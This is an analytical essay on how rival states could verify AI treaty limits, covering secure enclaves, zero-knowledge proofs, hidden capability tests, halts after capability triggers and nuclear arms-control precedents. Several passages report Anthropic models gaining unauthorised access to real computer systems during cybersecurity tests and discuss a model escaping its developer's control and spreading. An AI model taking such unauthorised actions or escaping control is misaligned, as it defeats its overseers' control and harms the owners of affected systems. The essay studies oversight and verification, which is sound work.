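An enclave protects both sides as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against one of them. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee depends on each user believing that such collusion is unlikely. China would have little reason to believe this if the chips came from Nvidia and Intel and an American company ran the cloud. Scher and Thiergart also write that Nvidia did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state hosting the test could attempt.

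The two states could run the same test on hardware from different countries, with each machine signing its result. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced the necessary hardware features. Schnabl and colleagues explain that this makes a false result harder to pass off, because each side can believe the signature it trusts, but that a flaw in any one of the designs can leak the secrets. An American company would have to load its model weights onto a Chinese chip to get the benefit.

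### Proofs that reveal only the result

With a zero-knowledge proof, a rival doesn't have to trust the chip manufacturer. The proof is a mathematical argument that a stated calculation gave a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing the inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer commits to its weights with a kind of fingerprint and rewrites the model's arithmetic as a very large set of equations. The checker then asks for values at random points, and a false step anywhere will almost certainly produce a contradiction. Each round of questions halves what remains to be checked, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

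In the example, the Chinese company would run the 200 questions itself and send back "over" or "under" with a proof, which the institute could check in seconds without learning anything else about the weights. But the company has to read the questions to run them, and in Liang and colleagues' protocol the auditor sends them openly. The proof keeps the model secret, but the test can't be reused once the company has seen it. This might work for questions that are safe to publish afterwards, but it would not work for questions that contain nuclear secrets.

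| Demonstration | Model | Protection | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 | Enclave with one H100 | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds went on transfer and computing |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, compressed | Enclave without an AI chip | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip |
| Trask and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Enclave with one H100 | Under 5 per cent extra computing, by Nvidia's figure |
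| zkLLM, in Xia and colleagues | 13 billion weights | Zero-knowledge proof | 803 seconds for a 2,048-token text |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | Zero-knowledge proof | 131 seconds for a 512-token text, main operations only |

Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of this kind as needing more research, because at frontier scale they cost orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could bear. That rating is right for proving every answer a company sells, but a treaty test covers far fewer answers. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 17 hours per question at zkLLM's speed, and 200 chips could prove the answers to all 200 questions in that time. Memory limits might make this estimate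 too low, and it would not hold for a realistic cyber test, in which a model works for a day or more with outside software and produces many millions of tokens. Existing provers also work on a copy of the model with its values rounded to whole numbers, so the proof applies to a close approximation of the model in use.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Realistic tests need people who can try a new approach when the first one fails. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre could do this, including by retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

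Baker and colleagues have the testing state supply and operate the computers, so that it can trust the results, while the developer's side controls the outside of the building to prevent leaks. The developer's side blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and lets out only the agreed amount of information. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a simpler arrangement in which a third party that everyone trusts hosts the test, though the United States and China would have to find such a party.

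An expert who watched a model solve a weapons problem would remember the solution, and a search at the door wouldn't stop them from leaving with it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might jointly build an AI system to do the testing. The two sides would presumably then erase it, along with whatever it learned. Both would have to be sure that nobody had trained it to favour one of them. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be hard to ensure the developer brings the right model to the building, so inspectors would still need to compare hashes.

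The parties could use optical splitters, which Cankaya and colleagues propose for data-centre gateways, to show the developer every outgoing signal. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any shared processor because a 2026 survey of ways to check chips for sabotage found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

### What warhead inspectors tried

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its design. An American field test in 1967 showed that inspectors who watched weapons being dismantled could learn classified information. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, in which a detector makes the full measurement, a computer analyses it, and the inspector sees only a red or green light.

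At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation on a classified weapon component. It checked six agreed attributes, including the plutonium's mass and isotopes, and displayed only whether the object met them. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002, but never brought an inspection agreement into force. Britain and Norway later designed and built a simpler barrier, showing that a state without nuclear weapons, in this case Norway, could take part.

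These projects left the equipment as the main source of mistrust. The warhead's owner worries that the detector might store or transmit secrets, while the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to give a passing result. The owner won't let the inspector take away a detector that has measured a secret object. One remedy is to build several identical detectors and let the inspector pick some at random to take apart and others to use. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser also built a prototype around a 1970s processor, which nobody could have designed to sabotage warhead inspections. Testers of AI models could also select equipment at random, but they can't use old chips because a frontier model needs the newest ones.

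A green light also proves only that the object has the agreed attributes. Negotiators tend to set loose thresholds because tight ones would reveal the design, but loose thresholds are easier to meet with something that isn't a warhead. Comparing each object with a reference warhead is stricter, but the inspector has to be sure that the reference is real.

In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make this comparison without recording the secret. The owner preloads detectors with the negative of the reference object's neutron image. If the inspected object matches, its image and the negative add up to a uniform count, so the inspector sees a blank image. The inspector chooses at random which detectors go behind which object, which stops the owner from preparing a negative to match a fake. In 2016, a team including Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could distinguish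 different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The demonstration didn't use a warhead, and inspectors would still need a way to find a genuine reference.

An AI test has a comparable weakness, because both sides must accept its questions as a fair measure of danger. The model may also change after the test if the company trains it further, whereas a warhead's plutonium will be much the same a month later.

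### The American rules that Washington kept private

The American government has already chosen to keep its own vetting of frontier models secret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for these voluntary reviews. On 4 August the White House went through a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Forlini reported that it had no plans to publish the text.

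Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that, under the June order, officials may classify the benchmarking that decides which models the framework covers, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a source told Nolan that it defines neither term clearly. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. During a review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit access even for the company's own staff.

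Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision baffling and wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected that rules meant to protect the public can't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the policy was turning into an arbitrary licensing system, and Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. Smaller companies feared that customers would prefer models with government approval.

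Officials have good reason to hide test questions about weapons, but less reason to hide which models the review covers, what counts as a security risk and how decisions are made, because a developer can't train a model on those. A treaty could keep the questions secret and publish the rest. If the United States offered China a clearance under the August framework, Chinese officials would have no published rule to check it against, and the head of an agency that spies on them would have decided which models needed review.

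### Is the hidden test any good?

Suppose every technical safeguard works, and an enclave that both sides trust reports "over". The Chinese government then knows that its company's model answered at least 120 of 200 hidden questions correctly, but not whether the questions were hard. An American institute that wanted to stop a competitor could fill the test with undergraduate biology questions, and the hash, the signature and the proof would all still be valid. A state could also protect its own company by approving a test on which no model could score 120.

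Having each side write half of the test creates the same problem as having American and Chinese assessors judge together. Depending on how the halves are combined, a state could write easy questions to block the other's companies or impossible ones to protect its own.

Random inspection of the questions would help. The institute could prepare 1,000 questions, publish a hash of each, and let the Chinese side choose 60 at random for a small panel of cleared experts to read. The institute would then drop those 60 from the test. If 5 per cent of the questions were bad, the panel would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95^60). But the panel would also read 60 possibly hazardous questions, which neither government would be likely to allow for nuclear weapon design.

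The parties could also check the test without reading it, by running it on older models whose weights are public. If it put a weak model that both countries have studied for years over the threshold, the test would clearly be too easy. This check costs little and reveals almost nothing about the test's contents. But it can't show that the test catches dangerous models, because for most of the feared abilities there is no agreed example of a model that has them.

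Harmless stand-in tasks, such as the virus-shell problem that OpenAI used for Astra, would remove the need to keep the subject matter secret, but rivals would then argue over how well the stand-in predicts the real danger. Scher and Thiergart expect securing the tests to be a fairly narrow engineering problem and improving their quality to be a long scientific one. Baker and colleagues likewise separate verifying a technical rule from asking whether the rule achieves what policymakers wanted.

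### What a compute limit exposes instead

Verifying a ban based on training compute doesn't require dangerous test questions. Two governments can argue openly about how many FLOP a training run used, because that number doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. Verification could still expose customers' requests, training code and perhaps military work in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make monitoring and enforcement easier.

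Zero-knowledge methods might help here too. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that a developer commit to its training plan, data and starting weights, while devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines. Auditors would then challenge random steps of the run, and the developer would prove, without revealing the model's architecture, that it followed the plan and stayed below the compute limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run. Earlier methods would have multiplied the cost by about 500,000, a figure they take from Baker and colleagues.

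They have not built the system, and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3. This excludes much of current frontier training. A proof about one declared run also doesn't show whether the same chips were used for another.

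Inspectors can check some sites without seeing any content, by reading a power meter or limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. A military operator might accept these checks more readily than a review of its code. A capability test can't avoid content in this way, because the tester has to ask the model dangerous questions and a person or a program has to grade the answers.

A capability-triggered halt can expose data centres as well as test questions, because inspectors must also look for training runs. A higher threshold would expose fewer data centres. The MIRI draft would put a military site with 1,000 H100s under close watch. A halt that tested only runs above 10^26 FLOP could leave that site uninspected, because the site would need more than three years to reach that total unless it could combine its chips with those of other sites.

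## After a trigger is reached, how is the halt itself checked?

Once evaluators find that a model has reached the trigger and both governments accept the result, the treaty forbids training that was previously legal, and inspectors must do the same work as they would under a ban. Gan's description of the verified pause in Plan A would also fit a ban. Under that pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

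A halt also brings a difficulty that a successful ban would avoid, because the dangerous model already exists.

### The run, the weights and the successor

Confirming that the run has stopped is the easiest part, because inspectors know where it was running. But a company won't leave thousands of chips idle, and Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should plan which other projects would use the chips. Inspectors then have to distinguish that replacement work from the forbidden run, using the same meters and logs they would use under a ban. The developer could also copy its latest checkpoint and continue training elsewhere. A thousand H100s at half their peak speed would need just over two days to add 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

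Checking that the weights are secure is harder. Alaga and Schuett want the developer to contain the model, for example by disconnecting its machines from all networks, and think this might eventually take military-grade security. Inspectors can examine the locks and the access logs, but they can't establish that nobody took a copy before the halt. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. *The Closing Window* concludes that a state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Inspectors can use a hash of the weights to recognise a copy, but only after they have found it.

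Inspectors can't prove that a model has been deleted, so they have to check whether it is being used. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training and inference. They write that governance has to concentrate on inference once a dangerous system exists. The MIRI draft generally permits inference, but that permission would have to end for a model that reached the trigger.

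*The Closing Window* gives two ways to enforce the halt. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or confirm that chips run only approved models. Either method has to reach every cluster able to run the dangerous model. A site needs about 3,200 H100s at peak speed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year, so before the trigger, monitors looking only for such runs might ignore smaller sites. Afterward, they would have to cover sites about 200 times smaller, because sixteen H100s can hold a one-terabyte model.

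How urgently inspectors need to reach the small sites depends on which capability triggered the halt. If the trigger was automated research, inspectors could reasonably start with the large sites, because sixteen chips would probably speed up AI research very little. If the model can design a pathogen, one running copy may be enough to cause harm, so the small sites are urgent too.

Barnett and colleagues also consider a model that has escaped its developer's control and spread to other people's computers. Their last-resort measures include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, though they say it is unclear whether this is technically feasible.

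### Telling the other developers

Other developers can't stop until they know that a trigger has been reached. Alaga and Schuett list three ways they could find out: the developer that reached it tells its rivals directly, announces the result publicly, or informs a third party, such as a shared auditor, which tells the others. Using a third party might also ease the antitrust problem that arises when competitors agree with each other to stop work.

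The closest thing to such a route between the United States and China is the incident channel that, as Wu reported, the two governments agreed in September to set up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents and a dialogue to share testing methods. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

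A treaty would have to require each alert to name the capability and the size of the training run, and require the receiving state to stop its own developers by a fixed time. Without the second requirement, an alert could do harm, because a rival's companies would learn from it that the capability is within reach.

### One company, similar models or everybody

A treaty can define the scope of a halt in at least three ways, and the choice changes the inspectors' work.

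| Who must stop | What inspectors watch | What can legally continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer whose model crossed | That company's chips, weights and staff | Equally advanced work at rival companies |
| Every developer with a similar model | The size, design and data of each run that might count as similar | Work that falls outside the definition |
| Everyone doing frontier training | All large groups of chips, declared or not | Smaller runs and permitted inference |

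A halt that covers only one developer is the easiest to check. It would suit a danger caused by a fault in that company's model training, but it would do little about a capability that other companies are about to reach. The halted company's engineers could also move to a rival.

The middle scope requires the most intrusive checks at each site. Alaga and Schuett suggest judging similarity by criteria such as compute, architecture and training material. Inspectors could estimate compute from chip records, but they would have to see code and data to compare the other two. Developers could redesign a model to escape the definition. A definition based on compute alone would, like any compute threshold, go out of date as training methods improved. Alaga and Schuett also warn that developers who are behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up. Those whose models are too small to count as similar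 would have the most to gain.

Stopping all frontier training turns the halt into a ban based on compute. Inspectors can mostly ignore each model's properties, but they have to check everywhere that frontier training could happen. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple version in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. Inspectors then check for one permitted activity instead of having to recognise every forbidden one. Companies could still stockpile data for later training, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

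The checks needed also depend on the length of the halt, because better algorithms gradually weaken a compute limit. *The Closing Window* predicts that governments will need some research restrictions if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. A three-year halt would need the interviews and code reviews of a research ban, though an eight-week halt could probably do without them.

### What has to exist before the trigger

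Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could support a halt and grade how ready the technology is for each. They rate 15 as high, meaning that no technical hurdle remains, 12 as medium, and eight as low, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. The table gives six measures that governments would need to start well before a trigger is reached.

| Measure | Readiness | Why it can't wait |
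|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Chips already sold get harder to trace with time |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium | The MIRI draft's own timetable for the smallest clusters runs into a second year |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | Owners have to replace or refit their hardware |
| Controls built into chips | Low | Engineers must design them before factories can make them |
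| Security for model weights | Medium | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Auditors inside companies | Medium | Governments must vet people and negotiate their access |

Governments could begin other measures within days, such as switching off a data centre, stopping a chip factory or forbidding the release of a model. A rival can check that a factory has closed from satellite images and its electricity use.

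The grades in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cover technology but not diplomacy. Regular inspections of data centres score high, although no state has agreed to let a rival's inspectors in. Barnett and colleagues also give a high grade to monitoring at data-centre level, which ranges from simple kill switches to recognising training from outside measurements. This grade is generous for the second method, which researchers had tested only on single chips and in simulation a year later. MIRI's website calls the paper's ideas relatively nascent.

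### Does a halt cost as much to verify as a ban?

According to *The Closing Window*, governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to stop it. If that is right, verifying a triggered halt costs at least as much as verifying a ban, because it requires about the same infrastructure, plus capability tests before the trigger and inference monitoring after it.

The AI Futures Project would start with a lighter regime and expand it. It thinks the American government could make its own companies pause today with essentially no further preparation, because auditors with deep access, protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties would be enough domestically. The rules would then tighten as the government learned to run them, and would ideally become international. Scher and colleagues also favour stages, beginning with transparency measures, even though their goal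 is a full ban. An advantage of a light regime is that most data centres are not inspected while it lasts, and they never will be if no model reaches the trigger.

The AI Futures Project accepts that an unprepared halt between states might be very expensive. Each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could check what they were being used for. If 80 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents stood idle, and each cost $30,000 and lasted four years, the wasted hardware alone would cost about $330 million a day, or $30 billion over three months. The AI Futures Project thinks a strict regime could start relatively quickly if countries had prepared for it, for example by refitting data centres to run only inference.

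The claim that a halt takes as much verification as a ban therefore holds for a long halt between rivals that trust each other very little. The claim is much weaker for a short pause inside one country, and *The Closing Window* says its measures matter less to governments that will accept lower assurance. Rivals can expand a light regime in time only if they have already built most of the heavier one without activating it, including a complete chip register and installed meters.

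*The Closing Window* warns that a state expecting a future prohibition might stockpile compute to keep some of it unmonitored. A published trigger would give every party that incentive while the light regime lasted.

### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic carried out a small halt in August 2026 and disclosed it on the last day of the month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July the company had reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Britain's AI institute reported another in early August. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

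Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed systems where it runs tests. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments were still paused pending manual review, and others pending an improved version of the monitoring software.

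An outsider could confirm very little about the pause. The announcement doesn't give exact dates or the number of environments affected. Other training continued, so a power meter on the building might have shown no change. Anthropic separately agreed to let METR read transcripts and interview staff about the security incidents for an initial eight weeks, and staff could share confidential information. METR's staff could presumably ask about the pause too, but nobody had assigned them to certify it.

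A halt to public use is easier to see. Earlier in the summer, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both for everyone, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. Customers could confirm that the models were no longer available to them, but not whether Anthropic's own staff were still using them.

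Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the companies' pauses a good first step. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's pause was neither predictable nor verifiable, since the company chose its scope and decided when to resume.

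### Before development restarts

A capability rarely goes away, and the next model will probably have more of it, so the parties have to decide when to end a halt by judging the safeguards rather than whether the model still crosses the trigger. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold for restarting higher than the danger threshold for stopping, with a more demanding and more varied set of tests. They expect that whoever decides will need some discretion, and that the other developers will want to resume before the one whose model caused the halt.

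Inspectors would also have to confirm that no developer gained ground during the halt. Developers could submit hashes of their latest checkpoints on the first day, and inspectors could require each developer to restart from the checkpoint that matches its hash. A developer that had trained in secret would then have to discard the result or hide it, although it would keep whatever its researchers had learned.

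Re-certification can fail even when the people doing it share a goal. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It returned those environments to training only after repairing and re-reviewing them. The company later acknowledged that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. Reviewers from a state that wanted to restart quickly would have a stronger motive to dismiss warnings.

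Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements could end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, sets conditions for ending the treaty entirely. He finds that the conditions easiest to verify tend to be the least accurate. Everyone can agree that a fixed date has arrived, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and companies could use the wait to prepare to race. A council of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments might reject its judgement. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

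He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had just started building one.

The restart needs its own limits, because factories may keep producing chips during the halt. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of sales, it would be about six times larger after two years. A training run that took 90 days before the halt could then take about 14, less time than OpenAI needed to decide whether Astra was dangerous. Finke envisages raising the compute limit gradually. Raising it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by doubling would take seven steps, and evaluators could test the new models at each step before the parties agreed to the next.

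## How large must a violation be to count?

Inspectors enforcing a compute limit that rises in steps must be able to tell when somebody has exceeded the current step, but they will not catch every violation. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that experts avoid the word "verifiability" because it implies unattainable certainty. They speak instead of "adequate" verification, with confidence ranging from high to very low. Treaty designers therefore choose the smallest violation that inspectors must be very likely to catch, and accept that smaller ones may get through. The smaller that violation is, the more sites inspectors must cover and the more innocent people they will suspect.

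### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The best-known figure of this kind is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency plans its inspections around this quantity when it checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It published these values in its first safeguards glossary in 1980 and still uses them.

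The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...", allowing for material lost during manufacture. As Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, people often wrongly describe it as the least material that could make a bomb. The agency uses this quantity, together with a target for how soon it should detect a diversion, to work out how often to visit each plant.

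The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Moore warns that if a state can build a weapon with less than the official quantity, the system has a gap that governments should at least acknowledge. The IAEA's 8-kilogram figure therefore depends on how much inspection member states will fund, as well as on how much plutonium a bomb needs.

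### Violations that change the military balance

The United States and the Soviet Union needed a different standard, because each already had thousands of warheads and a few hidden ones would have made little difference. The diplomat Paul Nitze gave one during Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the two countries destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) recounts that Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992 and added that inspectors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

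Critics objected that officials could use the word "significant" to excuse cheating. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) that incremental violations could alter the military balance. Its later paper *The Verification Issue* listed the Soviet missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk among the most serious breaches. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agrees that the radar was a clear violation but thinks it had no military significance. Another Heritage paper, *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, criticized Washington for failing to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961. Nitze's standard does assume that a government will respond if it detects a breach in time.

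*Verification: how much is enough?*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that only this standard can keep a verification system working, because a system that treats every violation as equally important cannot survive the political tension it creates. This seems right about single breaches, and Baker's addition answers much of Heritage's worry about breaches that accumulate.

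A treaty can also ban an activity entirely while requiring its inspectors to reliably catch only the violations large enough to matter. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, but negotiators designed its sensor network to detect openly conducted explosions above about one kiloton. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a 2002 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that inexperienced states would struggle to learn anything useful from smaller tests.

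### From FLOP to hidden chips

The MIRI draft doesn't separate the two in this way. Under its definitions, any unauthorised training that breaks the treaty's limits is presumed to be an attempt to create superintelligence. Read literally, this covers a university group that trains a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP (two weeks on 16 H100s) and forgets to report it. The presumption makes the law simple, but inspectors still have to decide how small a run they should be able to find.

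A first step is to convert FLOP into chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 32 chip-years. That could be 32 chips running for a year or 100,000 for under three hours. By this measure, 32 chip-years would be the ban's equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The table shows how the choice of figure affects the search for hidden sites, if a violator takes a year over the run.

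| Smallest run inspectors must catch | H100s needed | Power | Data centres at least that large | False alarms a year, if 1% look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.03 MW | About 39,000 | About 390 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | About 7,700 | About 77 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | About 1,500 | About 15 |

The data centre counts are rough. They come from a smooth curve through the two estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use, for sites above 10 megawatts and above 0.1 megawatts, and the top row extends the curve below the smaller of those sizes. They also leave out hospitals, factories and other buildings that resemble data centres, which would add most to the top row. Even so, lowering the threshold for a violation a hundredfold multiplies the number of sites by about 26. A violator who wanted to finish in three months would need four times as many chips and would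 be easier to find, so the right threshold also depends on how much warning the other parties need.

The threshold for a violation determines how much unexplained computing inspectors can tolerate at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart would have each operator show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the time of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1 per cent would be 200,000 chip-years a year, enough for about 6,300 runs of 10^24 FLOP or 63 runs of 10^26. Nobody could use all of this time, because it would be scattered over thousands of sites. But with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, almost every large, honest data centre would have enough unexplained time to look like a possible violator.

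One run of 10^24 FLOP also probably wouldn't defeat the treaty's purpose. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that size by mid-2025, and a violator that trained another by the same methods would gain little it couldn't download. As a precaution, Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger from 2025 algorithms. By Nitze's standard, then, a significant breach probably required at least 10^25 FLOP when they wrote, and that threshold falls as training methods improve.

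The draft's stricter limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is about three years of computing on one H100, or 17 minutes at a site with 100,000 of them. Inspectors could not reliably find such a run by adding up chip-hours. They would need direct evidence of the work, such as logs or recordings from the chips.

Treaty designers could define the significant breach as a number of hidden chips instead of FLOP. This is closer to the IAEA's method, because chips are a means to a model as plutonium is a means to a bomb, and inspectors could act before any training began. But the comparison understates the danger, because 8 kilograms of plutonium makes roughly one bomb, while 32 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP every year. Like the IAEA's figure, the limit Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, is a compromise between the danger and what inspectors can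 detect. They chose it partly because smaller clusters become too hard to find, and they say it may have to fall to eight.

A secret improvement in algorithms has no comparable unit, though its efficiency gain could serve as one. If training a dangerous model took 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold gain would be significant because it would bring the model within the 10^24 limit. But the violator can use the method in every later run, so inspectors can't safely ignore a small amount of knowledge as they might ignore a few chips.

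### When the breach is a missed step

Under a capability-triggered halt, the possible violations are mostly failures to follow a procedure. A developer might hide a training run, skip or falsify a test, report a result late, or continue training after a model scores just over the threshold. The harm depends on what the model can do, which the procedure was supposed to establish. Inspectors who discover a skipped test may therefore be unable to tell whether the model is harmless or whether it is dangerous enough that skipping the test could defeat the agreement.

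Inspectors could at least estimate the odds that a hidden run is dangerous. In the invented example, two of the 40 frontier runs a year produced models over the threshold. If developers were ten times as likely to hide a dangerous run as a harmless one, about a third of hidden runs would be dangerous (20 out of 58). That would justify treating every hidden frontier run as serious, even though most would turn out to be harmless. Without a test result, inspectors would measure the run in FLOP. A halt that covers runs above 10^26 FLOP therefore has a significant quantity of about 3,200 chip-years, a hundred times the ban's.

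Inspectors can make up for a skipped test by testing the model when they discover the omission, but only if the developer has kept the model. A treaty would need to treat a deleted model as one that had failed, or developers would have a reason to delete the evidence. A falsified test is serious whatever the model can do, because inspectors must then doubt everything else the developer has reported. A late report matters little if the model sat unused during the delay, but even a week's delay is serious if the model was writing code for its successor.

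A score just over the threshold is the weakest of these grounds for an accusation. On the earlier test of 200 questions, with a threshold of 120 correct answers, a model that averages 115 would reach the threshold by luck on about one attempt in four. One extra correct answer is poor evidence of danger, so the treaty needs a rule for retesting, under which the violation is continuing to train before the retest is complete.

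Once a model has clearly crossed the threshold, the quantity that matters can shrink to a single stolen copy.

### Trivial breaches and gradual ones

Strict rules produce many small violations. In 1993 the American government listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. The Soviets had carried missiles on their launchers in transit, made errors in their declared data, moved training launchers without notice, left two missiles at a base, and briefly parked others outside the agreed boundaries. They had also refused for ten days to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judges none of these militarily significant and attributes most to sloppiness. The Soviet Union had meanwhile destroyed 1,846 missiles, but the American report devoted about twenty times as much space to violations as to compliance.

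An AI treaty would produce many more such cases. If a register of 20 million chips had one wrong entry in a thousand, inspectors would face 20,000 discrepancies. SIPRI warns that trying too hard to catch everything creates ambiguities and suspicions, which undermine the confidence that the system was meant to build.

Loose rules let a party approach the limit and cross it gradually. Because the MIRI draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unreported, a developer could give an existing model a hundred successive runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP, totaling almost ten times the limit on post-training. Sixteen H100s could do this in about two years. A treaty can close this gap by adding together all the training a model receives, but inspectors would then need to know about the small runs too. Under a halt, small untested upgrades could add up in the same way.

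Repeated violations give inspectors more chances to detect them. The Arms Control Association lists six things that a state must do to hide an underground nuclear test, such as trapping the radioactive gas. If each succeeds nine times in ten, one test has about a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, and three tests have about a 15 per cent chance. The risk of detection grows in the same way for a violator who needs many small training runs, but not for one who needs only one good algorithm or one copy of a model.

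Baker's requirement suggests a workable compromise, in which the rules stay strict but the response depends on the pattern of violations. Inspectors would record a late report or a missing chip without accusing anyone, but several such lapses by the same company in a year would lead to a closer inspection. The MIRI draft requires a state that finds an illegal training run on its own territory to report and halt it, which gives honest governments a way to deal with mistakes.

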